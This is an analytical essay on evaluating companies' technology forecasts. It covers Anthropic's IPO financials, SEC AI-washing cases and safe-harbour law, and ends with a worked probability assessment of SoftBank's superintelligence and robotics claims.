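Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to about 47%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, but heavier use more than made up for this.

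The two losses have different causes. Anthropic, quoted by Rijo, attributes the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of the net loss came from notes that lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Charges of this kind made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of the year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $104 billion is therefore weak evidence that AI is unprofitable, because most of it reflects investors' optimism about Anthropic.

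The company's commitments are a stronger reason for doubt. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, so if sales stopped growing, the computing bill alone would use up all of it.

Customers have not made commitments to match Anthropic's own. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. An earlier version of the accounts listed $630 billion of infrastructure deals, and Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount. However, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

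Some of the value of AI goes to suppliers whether or not Anthropic's forecast comes true. Anthropic has pledged at least $390 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. In the second quarter, it spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion revenue on computing. OpenAI's reported costs for 2025 were $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Customers keep another part of the value, since a business normally pays for AI only if it expects to gain more than the price. BCG assumed in 2021 that users would keep 80% of the value of quantum computing. If the gains from AI are divided similarly, a company could forecast the total correctly and still receive only a small share.

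In November, Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above the range it had announced, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. That was below the expected valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion that Tully had reported three weeks earlier. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, still thought it too high given the uncertainty about the size of the market and Anthropic's protection from competitors. To earn 5% a year on $1.5 trillion, the company would need an annual profit of $75 billion, which is more than its annualised revenue in the third quarter.

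## How much should the author's interest count?

Most people who publish convergence forecasts gain if others believe them. A company may want investors, customers or staff, and a consultancy may want clients. This interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. How much it matters depends partly on the kind of statement made.

### Forecast, target, commitment or slogan

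A strategy document may contain four kinds of statement that look much alike on the page. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "Humanoid robots will work in most car plants by 2032" | Would the company have been mistaken if this did not happen? |
| Target | "We aim to sell 50,000 robots a year by 2032" | Would a miss mean that the company had fallen short, even if it never expected to succeed? |
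| Spending commitment | "We have ordered $2 billion of robot parts" | What would it cost the company to cancel? |
| Slogan | "The age of convergence has begun" | Can anyone describe a result that would prove this false? If not, it is a slogan. |

Managers sometimes set a target they expect to miss, because a hard one keeps people working. A company that aims for 50,000 robots might privately expect 30,000, so an assessor should ask for the expected number as well. Journalists often report targets as predictions. Mark Zuckerberg's goal of a billion people in the metaverse, for example, was reported as something he had "predicted".

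Spending announcements also vary in how binding they are. A company can drop a plan to "invest up to $10 billion" at no cost, but cancelling a signed order may cost nearly as much as keeping it. The share of Anthropic's infrastructure deals that the company cannot cancel is therefore more informative than the total.

### What US law protects

*Forward-looking statement* is the legal term for a company's published statement about its future. In 1995 Congress created a *safe harbour* for such statements, which protects companies from some investor lawsuits when their expectations turn out wrong. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, Congress wanted to encourage companies to publish more about their expectations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, later observed that companies had not used the protection to publish more or better forecasts.

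The definition in U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* covers projections of revenue, plans for products and the assumptions behind both, so the law treats forecasts and targets alike. A company can defeat a private lawsuit over such a statement in any of three ways:

- It labelled the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results different.
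- The statement was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to affect a reasonable investor's decision. Courts often put vague optimism in this group, so a slogan is legally safe because it promises so little.
- The investor cannot prove that the executive responsible actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

One of these is enough, so the law, read literally, could protect a forecast that executives knew was false if they attached good enough warnings.

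A meaningful warning must identify important factors that could cause results to differ materially from the forecast. Saying "the future is uncertain" doesn't meet that standard. A robot maker would do better to disclose that a single supplier makes all its hand motors and has no spare capacity. In a 2015 case about the electronics company Harman, a federal appeals court also held that a warning is not meaningful if it is misleading in light of what has already happened.

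A company can therefore make its vision statement as grand and vague as it likes, but the warnings in the same document protect it best when they are specific. AOL and Time Warner put the risk of failing to integrate their businesses in the legal cautions, not in the passages about convergence.

Risk factors have their own bias. Lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence that it will occur. A risk is more informative if it is new this year or is listed with a supplier's name or a sum of money. Omissions can also be informative. If a company's vision includes quantum computers in its factories by 2035 but quantum computing appears nowhere in its risk factors or spending, the company is probably not relying on it.

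In the official text of August 2025, the safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case. It does not cover companies outside the public reporting system, companies that issue penny stocks, or statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It also does not require companies to update their forecasts, so a company that says nothing about an old predicted date may no longer believe it.

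### The SEC's cases over AI claims

Since 2024 the SEC has pursued companies and executives for what its officials call "AI washing", or false claims about the use of AI. SEC (2024) announced the first penalties, against two investment advisers. Other cases were against the founder of the shopping app Nate, in SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), and the head of the advertising company Kubient, described in *The First Real Test*, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. All four defendants had allegedly lied about what their technology could already do. SEC's *Destiny Robotics Corp., et al* (2024) and *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) concern promises about the future, which makes them closer to convergence forecasts.

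| Defendant | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well | It did not have the AI it described | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Head of Kubient, September 2024 | Its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | The company had analysed no actual data | A year and a day in prison, in a parallel criminal case |
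| Destiny Robotics, October 2024 | It would deliver a humanoid home assistant by 2023 | It had "no realistic possibility" of doing so | $50,000 penalty for the founder, who also repaid about $14,000 |
| Founder of Nate, April 2025 | AI completed purchases without human involvement | Contract workers entered many of the orders by hand | Pleaded not guilty; case still open in mid-2026 |
| GenesisAI, August 2026 | Its revenue would reach as much as $250 million by 2024 | The projections "lacked any reasonable basis" | $50,000 penalty for the founder, who also repaid about $59,000 |

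Destiny Robotics, GenesisAI and the two advisers settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court has tested the SEC's claims about them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects the Nate case to be the first of its kind to reach trial.

In the two cases about the future, the SEC alleged that the companies had no good grounds for their forecasts when they made them. It did not rely on the forecasts having failed. GenesisAI's marketplace for AI products was still in testing until 2022, and its waiting list of customers did not exist. An assessor can apply the same test by asking what the company knew on the day it published the forecast. Whether the forecast later came true does not show whether it had good grounds, because the outcome also depends on luck.

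The penalties are a weak deterrent. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, and its founder's payments come to about 2% of that. Enforcement is also rare. According to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the SEC brought 348 actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, fewer than the year before. Private lawsuits have become more common. Quinn Emanuel counts seven AI-related class actions by investors in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Nearly all the defendants in the SEC's AI cases were small firms or their founders, so the absence of a case against a large company is hardly evidence that its forecasts are sound.

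### A reward for the claim itself

Investors sometimes pay for the claim whether or not there is any technology behind it. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 firms that took "dotcom" names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% beyond what movements in the wider market explain (their cumulative *abnormal return*).

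The rise in price after a name change was similar for firms with a lot of internet business and firms with almost none, so real changes of business do not seem to explain it. The researchers did not find that prices drifted back down afterwards, but the boom they were studying had not yet ended. Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005), in *Changing Names with Style*, found a similar effect among mutual funds. Funds renamed after a fashionable investment style took in 28% more money than expected over the following year. The funds performed no better, and investors favoured them even if their holdings did not match the new name.

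The evidence from the AI boom is less uniform. Lamont, in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, counted 33 AI-themed name changes on major US exchanges between 2023 and April 2026. That month the shoe company Allbirds announced it would become an AI computing business called NewBird AI, and its shares rose 582% in a day. Myseum rose 129% after adding ".AI" to its name. Lamont knew of no spectacular rises among the other examples he listed. He also warned that the share prices of very small companies often move strangely. Almost all the firms in the 2001 study were small and traded outside the main exchanges.

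The reward can disappear quickly. Brown (2026), in *A rose AI by any other name*, reports that Allbirds shares rose from just over $2 to more than $24, then fell back below $10 by the end of the month. Shares in Algorhythm, a former karaoke company, tripled after it announced a plan to use AI to cut empty truck journeys by 70%. Shares in three established logistics companies fell by 15% to 25% on the same news. By late April, Algorhythm had shipped no product, and its share price had returned to where it was when the company sold karaoke products.

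These studies show that a company without the technology can gain from claiming to have it, at least for a while, but not that most companies making such claims are lying.

### What insiders know

People inside a company also have evidence that outsiders lack. Staff at an AI laboratory, for example, can try its new models before the public can. Sarma and colleagues note that the laboratories hold the most informative data on how much AI speeds up AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes. Company leaders' recent forecasts of AI capability were only slightly too optimistic overall, so a reader who took them seriously would have done better than one who ignored them because of the leaders' interest.

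A company can choose which evidence to release. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned model to a public leaderboard, where it was substantially different from the version people could download. Both episodes are reasons to give more weight to tests that someone outside the company designed and ran, though neither proves that the models lacked the claimed abilities.

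### Spending as evidence

Spending is usually better evidence of belief than words, because a company that is wrong loses the money. Sarma and colleagues rate investment as a highly robust sign that the industry expects progress soon. They say the rating reflects how consistent and independent the signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

The telecoms industry of the late 1990s is the standard warning. Companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable at a time when many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. The faster rate had held only briefly, around 1995 and 1996. The gap between the two rates grows enormously:

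- doubling every 100 days for three years: 2^(1,095/100), or nearly 2,000-fold growth
- doubling every year for three years: 2³, or eightfold growth

Equipment makers also found ways to send far more data through each fibre, which added to the surplus. Most of the new fibre was idle in 2002, when Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt. WorldCom's bankruptcy followed an accounting fraud. The cables worked, and much of the fibre later came into use. The spending was good evidence that the companies could build networks and believed in the demand, but no evidence that the demand existed.

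It also matters whose money is at risk. Some telecoms suppliers, including Lucent, lent customers the money to buy their equipment, so the orders partly reflected the suppliers' own optimism. Investors now have a similar worry about AI companies that invest in and buy from one another. *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports that the SEC is examining what AI companies tell investors, amid concern that such circular deals have fed a bubble. *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Prentice did not connect any particular deal to the SEC's review.

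An assessor should give more weight to money from an outside customer who has tried the product than to money from a supplier or from shareholders who have only read the forecast. Spending is also weaker evidence if it would pay off even if the forecast were wrong. For example, a company that buys general-purpose chips can use them or rent them out even if AGI never arrives.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

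A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. The prediction became known as Moore's law.

A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software, which come from different companies. None of them wants to pay for a generation that the others will not be ready for. A shared date removes much of that risk. Each company invests in time to meet it, the parts arrive together, and that success makes the next date more believable. In the 1990s the US chip industry's association built its technology roadmaps around Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip-makers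 knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it.

Belief alone did not sustain Moore's law. The trend already existed in 1965, components could physically keep shrinking for decades, and customers kept paying for better chips. Progress slowed once components were so small that shrinking them further became much harder and more expensive, even though the whole industry still wanted the law to hold. At Hakone in 1992, Apple tried to coordinate the makers of handheld devices. They had a shared forecast but no established trend, and the attempt produced few deals.

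Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic AGI forecasts attract money and talented people, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. An alarming forecast may also lead governments to regulate, which could delay or prevent what it predicted. A grader would then have to mark the forecast as wrong even though it might have come true if everyone had ignored it. Forecasters can avoid this by making the forecast conditional on no such response, as the AI Futures Project did when it excluded a deliberate slowdown from its November dates.

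Belief in a forecast can help it come true when what is missing is something money can buy. A company whose share price rises on a robot forecast may be able to fund the chips, factories and engineers it needs to build the robots. But money cannot guarantee that anyone will discover a method that nobody yet has. Shared belief also makes agreement less informative, so five chief executives who name the same year may provide little more evidence than one. The RAND researchers warn that forecasters and AI laboratories have overlapping social circles and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

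### A rule for discounting

The useful question about an interested author is how much more likely the author would be to make the statement if it were going to come true than if it were not. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a number:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is right ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is wrong)

Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company will have a humanoid robot working factory shifts by 2031. The chances in the table are invented.

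| Evidence | Chance if the claim is right | Chance if the claim is wrong | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company says the robot "will" be ready | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| It signs orders for parts that it cannot cancel | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| The robot passes a month-long trial run by an independent factory | 45% | 5% | 69% |
| The company postpones the robot by a year | 10% | 40% | 6% |

The confident statement hardly changes the estimate, and does not lower it, because a company would probably make it whether or not it was true. Marking a claim down because its author gains from it makes sense only if companies make such claims more often when they are wrong. The last row shows the value of a statement against the author's interest. Each row starts separately from 20%, and multiplying the ratios together would be a mistake if the same optimism produced both the statement and the orders.

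The assessor should also avoid discounting twice for the same bias. If the company has published enough old forecasts to calculate r, the measure of how well its inside estimates have predicted outcomes, past bias has already lowered r. A further deduction for self-interest would count that bias again, unless the company has more to gain now than it did then, for example because it is about to sell shares.

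The same rule applies to evidence from critics. An investor who has bet against a company gains if its forecast looks foolish, and a firm that sells protection against quantum computers gains if those computers seem close.

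## What does a full assessment look like for one company?

SoftBank Group is a Japanese technology investor that Masayoshi Son founded and still runs. It controls the chip designer Arm and owns a large stake in OpenAI. It plans to combine chips, data centres, power stations and robots with *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI far more intelligent than people. Its documents contain enough dates and figures for a full assessment, although its boldest claims are among the least precise.

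### What SoftBank has claimed

SoftBank Group's *Message from Our CEO* (2025) sets out Son's strategy, and his *CEO Message* (2026) revises it. The claim about robots comes from SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025). The claim about Arm's revenue comes from Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q4 2026 earnings summary*, an automated summary of SoftBank's results.

| Subject | Claim | Made | Kind |
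|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | "Bringing ASI to life" while Son is in his 70s | June 2026 | Capability |
| Chips | Arm designs in "up to 50%" of leading cloud companies' new server chips in 2025 | June 2025 | Market |
| Chips | Arm's revenue to grow fivefold by 2030 | May 2026 | Market |
| Data centres | 10 gigawatts in Ohio and 5 in France | March and May 2026 | Deployment |
| Energy | 10 gigawatts of power generation in Ohio | March 2026 | Deployment |
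| Robots | To "fuse Artificial Super Intelligence and robotics" | October 2025 | Capability and deployment |
| AI industry | A few "ASI leaders" to produce value equal to at least 5% of world GDP in ten years | June 2025 | Market |
| SoftBank | To be "the world's No.1 ASI platform provider" in ten years | June 2025 | Company profit |
| SoftBank | Net asset value of ¥1 quadrillion in 2042 | June 2026 | Company profit |

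A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Net asset value* is the value of SoftBank's shareholdings minus its net debt. A quadrillion is 1,000 trillion.

Son's claim about world GDP is a forecast, because he wrote that he believes it. Becoming number one is a target. The chip claim for 2025 is "up to 50%", so only a share above 50% would prove it wrong. Neither message gives a completion date for the data centres or the robots.

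SoftBank's definition of ASI has also changed. The 2025 message defines it as AI that surpasses the human brain. At that month's shareholder meeting, Son described it as 10,000 times better than human intelligence, according to GMT Eight's *SoftBank sets sights on leading the Artificial Super Intelligence race* (2025). A year later he added that it must be "guided by wisdom". With that addition, SoftBank could deny that a rival's system was ASI no matter how capable it was.

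SoftBank is much more cautious about the near future than the distant one. Its ABB announcement gives no profit forecast for the current year because of "a large number of uncertain factors", yet Son has named a figure for 2042. Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026) reports that he plans to lead the company for another 10 or 15 years, so he expects to leave before 2042. SoftBank Group's *The 46th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) disclaims any duty to update such statements.

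### Rules for deciding the claims

The rules below share a deadline of 30 June 2035, ten years after Son first declared the goal. An independent panel would judge them.

| Claim | Event and threshold |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system outperforms leading specialists in at least 95 of 100 non-physical fields that the panel lists in advance |
| Chips | At least half of the server processors that the five largest cloud companies bought in the past year use Arm designs, and SoftBank still controls Arm |
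| Data centres | At least 7.5 of the 15 gigawatts in Ohio and France are running |
| Energy | At least 5 gigawatts of the Ohio generating plant is running |
| Robots | Companies that SoftBank controls have 10,000 robots working for paying customers and switching between tasks on spoken instructions |
| Combination | A superintelligent system runs in SoftBank's data centres and directs its robots at 100 customers' sites |
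| Leadership | SoftBank's profit from AI, including its share of profits at companies it partly owns, is among the world's five largest |

These rules are generous. They accept half of the planned construction, and fifth place instead of first.

The other claims need their own rules. Arm's revenue must reach $24.6 billion in 2030, five times the base year's $4.92 billion. The combined annual AI revenue of the five largest sellers of AI must reach 5% of world GDP by June 2035. SoftBank's net asset value must reach ¥1 quadrillion at the end of a quarter in 2042. The last rule should also require about ¥176,000 a share, compared with ¥13,000 in June 2026, because SoftBank could raise the total by selling new shares.

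### Starting probabilities

The probabilities below are the author's judgement.

| Claim | On its own | If the claims above it come true | Plausible range for the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 50% | 50% | 25–75% |
| Chips | 70% | 75% | 60–90% |
| Data centres and energy | 45% | 55% | 35–75% |
| Robots | 30% | 45% | 25–65% |
| Combination | 6% | 40% | 25–60% |
| Leadership | 7% | 20% | 10–40% |

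**Superintelligence.** Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the best starting point is current forecasts. The LEAP panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and AGI is a lower standard than superintelligence. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Most of the recent capability forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, which favours the earlier date, but superintelligence would have to outperform leading specialists in nearly every field, which is harder than either milestone.

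The claim about chips extends an existing trend in computing, and Albright's panel judged about 80% of the 1967 computing and communications forecasts correct. The estimate for this claim is a little lower than 80% because cloud companies could change suppliers and SoftBank could sell its controlling stake.

**Data centres and energy** share one estimate because a shortage of permits, money or equipment would delay both. In the closest earlier cases, telecoms companies did lay their fibre in the 1990s, but Waymo now gives about 7% of the daily rides in its 2018 plan. Changes to SoftBank's plans for buying power equipment for American data centres have already cost it $3.7 billion in six months, according to Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026). The company attributed the changes to the projects' "evolving requirements", which could mean different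 equipment or less of it. Many winners of the November midterm elections have also promised to slow data-centre construction.

**Robots.** In Albright's study, no more than half of the forecasts in any physical field were correct. SoftBank also has to own the companies that succeed. In October 2025 it agreed to buy ABB's robotics business for $5.375 billion and expected to complete the purchase in mid-to-late 2026. By August 2026 it expected to complete it by the end of its fiscal year in March 2027, according to Eastmoney's *软银：正等待ABB机器人业务交易的审批* (2026).

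On 4 November SoftBank received notice that China had prohibited it from buying ABB's robotics business there. EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026) reports that neither company has explained what this means for the rest of the deal. China is ABB Group's second-largest market. Even a completed purchase would not guarantee growth, since the robotics business's revenue was $2.26 billion in 2022 and $2.28 billion in 2024. SoftBank has other routes into robotics, including its investments in Berkshire Grey, AutoStore, Agile Robots and Skild AI.

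Reports conflict on whether SoftBank has begun mass-producing its own robots. Eastmoney's *软银机器人已开始量产 拟今年完成收购ABB机器人业务* (2026) quotes Son telling shareholders in June that mass production had begun at a factory. Seo (2026), in *Son Masayoshi says there is no time to retire*, described the announcement at the same meeting as a plan to begin. An assessor should wait for a customer's account before deciding which report is correct.

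**Combination.** Interactive television had working parts in 1993 but no common standard and few interested buyers. Factories already use AI and robots together, so this combination has better prospects. But a factory owner may prefer a rival's robots or want the software to run on site.

**Leadership.** SoftBank's stake in OpenAI would not be enough to make it one of the industry's leaders, even if Son's forecast for the industry came true. The 2025 message puts 5% of world GDP in ten years at about ¥1,300 trillion, or $9 trillion at the exchange rate it uses, and suggests profit margins near 50%. If five companies, including OpenAI, shared the resulting $4.5 trillion profit equally, each would earn $900 billion. SoftBank planned to own about 13% of OpenAI by October 2026, according to Digital Look's *SoftBank profits soar to 32bn as OpenAI bet bears fruit*, so its share would be $117 billion,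 about an eighth of what each leader would earn. SoftBank would have to earn the rest from Arm, data centres and robots.

As with any interested author, Son's confidence hardly affects these estimates.

### The three separate financial claims

| Claim | What it requires | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's revenue grows fivefold by 2030 | Growth of 40–45% a year from autumn 2026 | 25% |
| AI leaders' revenue reaches 5% of world GDP by mid-2035 | About $9 trillion a year | 10% |
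| SoftBank's net asset value reaches ¥1 quadrillion in 2042 | Growth of 17.7% a year for 16 years | 10% |

Arm's revenue was $1.44 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) investor relations material*. That was about 27% more than a year earlier, so growth has to speed up considerably. It might, partly because Arm now sells its own processors as well as licensing designs. Arm had orders of more than $2 billion for its "AGI CPU", according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. Despite its name, the chip is an ordinary data-centre processor, and it is not evidence that AGI is near.

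On the second claim, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of just over $100 billion in July 2026. The five American technology giants that Son names as models had combined sales of about $2 trillion across all their products in 2025.

Son supports the third claim by pointing out that net asset value grew 25-fold from 2010 to 2026. That figure depends heavily on the end date. Net asset value was ¥40.1 trillion at the end of March 2026 and ¥74 trillion on 23 June, so growth measured to March would have been about 13-fold. Shares in Arm alone were worth ¥55 trillion in June, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). The starting point for the 2042 target therefore depends largely on Arm's share price on one day.

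A simple model of share prices gives a rough probability. It assumes that the logarithm of net asset value follows a bell curve:

chance of success = 1 − Φ[(ln 13.5 − 16 × ln(1 + g)) ÷ (σ × √16)]

Here 13.5 is the required multiple, g is the median growth rate, σ is the annual volatility and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If we assume g is 5% and σ is 35%, the chance is about 10%. Raising g to 8% increases the chance to 16%.

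### Combining the estimates

Multiplying the conditional estimates gives the probability of the whole claim:

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

The first four probabilities allow for dependence between the claims, because superintelligence would increase demand for chips and data centres and could help engineers design robots. The joint probability of these claims is 9.3%, compared with 4.7% if they were independent. Requiring that the technologies also be combined successfully lowers it to 3.7%, and requiring that SoftBank lead as well lowers it to 0.7%.

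Using the bottom of every range gives 0.03%, and using the top gives 8%. The six estimates are unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the same direction. If their errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, leaving a range of about 0.2% to 2%. But a mistake about the pace of AI would affect several estimates at once, so 0.2% to 4% is a safer range.

| Estimate changed | Result at the low end | Result at the high end |
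|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Superintelligence | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Robots | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Combination | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Data centres and energy | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Chips | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The result depends most on whether SoftBank would be among the winners and least on chips, where its position is strongest. An investor would therefore learn more by studying SoftBank's competitors than by reading another forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

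### How Son's earlier forecasts turned out

In 2010 Son presented a thirty-year vision for SoftBank. He now writes that its "brain computer" is "precisely what is now called ASI", and that the predicted future is becoming reality. The general direction was right, since computers do learn and some control robots. But Son is judging his forecast generously, because he matched an old phrase to a new term after seeing what happened.

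The vision also had a measurable target, a market value of ¥200 trillion by 2040. SoftBank's market value was ¥37 trillion in June 2026, so it must grow by about 13% a year to reach that target. The target is demanding but much easier to reach than the new one for 2042.

When SoftBank bought Arm for $32 billion in 2016, Son forecast a trillion connected devices within about 20 years. By June 2025, customers had shipped 325 billion Arm-based chips since the company began. They were shipping about 30 billion a year, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Investor Update summary* (2025). At that rate, the trillionth chip would ship around 2047, more than ten years late. Far fewer connected devices are in use, because many devices contain several chips and people have thrown many away.

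Yet the purchase was a great success. SoftBank's Arm shares were worth about $340 billion in June 2026, largely because of demand from AI data centres. Son chose the right company even though the forecast he made at the time is well behind schedule.

His record with robots is worse. In 2014, SoftBank introduced Pepper, a humanoid robot it promoted as able to read emotions. It stopped production in 2020 after making about 27,000. Pepper could greet customers and hold simple conversations, but few businesses found enough work for it. SoftBank built and sold a robot without creating much of a market, which is why the rule for robots above requires useful work. This history is already part of the 30% estimate, so it should not lower the result again.

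Son's dates for advanced AI have moved several times.

| Date of statement | Forecast | Latest year it allows |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | A computer with an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years | 2047 |
| October 2023 | AGI within ten years | 2033 |
| June 2024 | ASI 10,000 times as intelligent as people in about ten years | 2034 |
| February 2025 | AGI sooner than the two to three years he had given before | About 2027 |
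| June 2026 | ASI while he is in his 70s | 2037 |

None of these deadlines has passed, and the most recent forecast has a few years left. Between 2017 and 2024, Son moved his dates for superintelligence much earlier, as many other forecasters did. The table is mainly a reason not to treat any one of his dates as precise.

SoftBank has a better record on promises that depend mostly on its own money. In June 2025 it expected to complete its purchase of the chip designer Ampere between October 2025 and March 2026. It did so on 25 November, as SoftBank Group's *Completion of Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025) confirms. It also committed up to $32.2 billion to OpenAI and had invested $34.6 billion by the end of March 2026. These cases support the estimate for data centres more than the one for robots, because building data centres depends more on money than developing robots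 does.

### Why 0.7% may be too low

The case for a much higher number starts with superintelligence arriving early. If it arrived in 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher, it would have about seven years to design better robots, find sites for power stations and write the software that joins everything together. That would raise all the later estimates. An assessor who accepted this could reasonably use 85% for superintelligence, 85% for chips, 80% for each of the next three and 35% for leadership, for a product of 13%.

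That calculation depends on superintelligence overcoming delays in construction and regulation as well as in engineering. Superintelligence could not have made China approve the ABB purchase. But years of very fast technical progress might change what governments allow, and an estimate based on ordinary projects could easily miss this.

A second argument is that the full claim includes parts an investor may not need. SoftBank could become one of the five most profitable AI companies through Arm and OpenAI without selling any intelligent robots. Suppose its chance of reaching the top five by any route is 10% if superintelligence arrives and 4% otherwise. The overall probability is then 7%, almost ten times that of the full claim. SoftBank's shares could also do well even if it ranked far below the top five.

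SoftBank's investment record strengthens this argument. Its OpenAI stake had cost $34.6 billion and was worth $79.6 billion on paper in March 2026. But despite Son's belief in AI, SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares in early 2019, before most of the AI boom. The chip-maker became one of the boom's biggest winners.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

Each row below starts from 0.7% and changes only one estimate. The sizes of the changes are again the author's judgement.

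| Observation by the end of 2028 | Estimate changed | New result |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the LEAP panel agrees that AGI exists | Superintelligence, to 85% | 1.3% |
| Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete slows sharply | Superintelligence, to 30% | 0.4% |
| The first gigawatt in Ohio is running | Data centres and energy, to 75% | 1.0% |
| Construction in Ohio has not begun | Data centres and energy, to 30% | 0.4% |
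| Customers report 1,000 SoftBank robots doing varied work with little human help | Robots, to 65% | 1.1% |
| SoftBank abandons the ABB purchase | Robots, to 35% | 0.6% |
| SoftBank's debt rises from about a tenth of its assets to over a quarter, and it sells OpenAI shares to repay lenders | Leadership, to 10% | 0.4% |

Arm's sales are worth checking every quarter. Revenue of more than $3 billion in the last quarter of 2028 would put Arm roughly on course for its 2030 target. SoftBank's quarterly profit is much less useful, because it depends heavily on share prices. SoftBank reported a profit of ¥2.5 trillion for July to September 2025 and a loss of ¥1.1 trillion for the same months of 2026.
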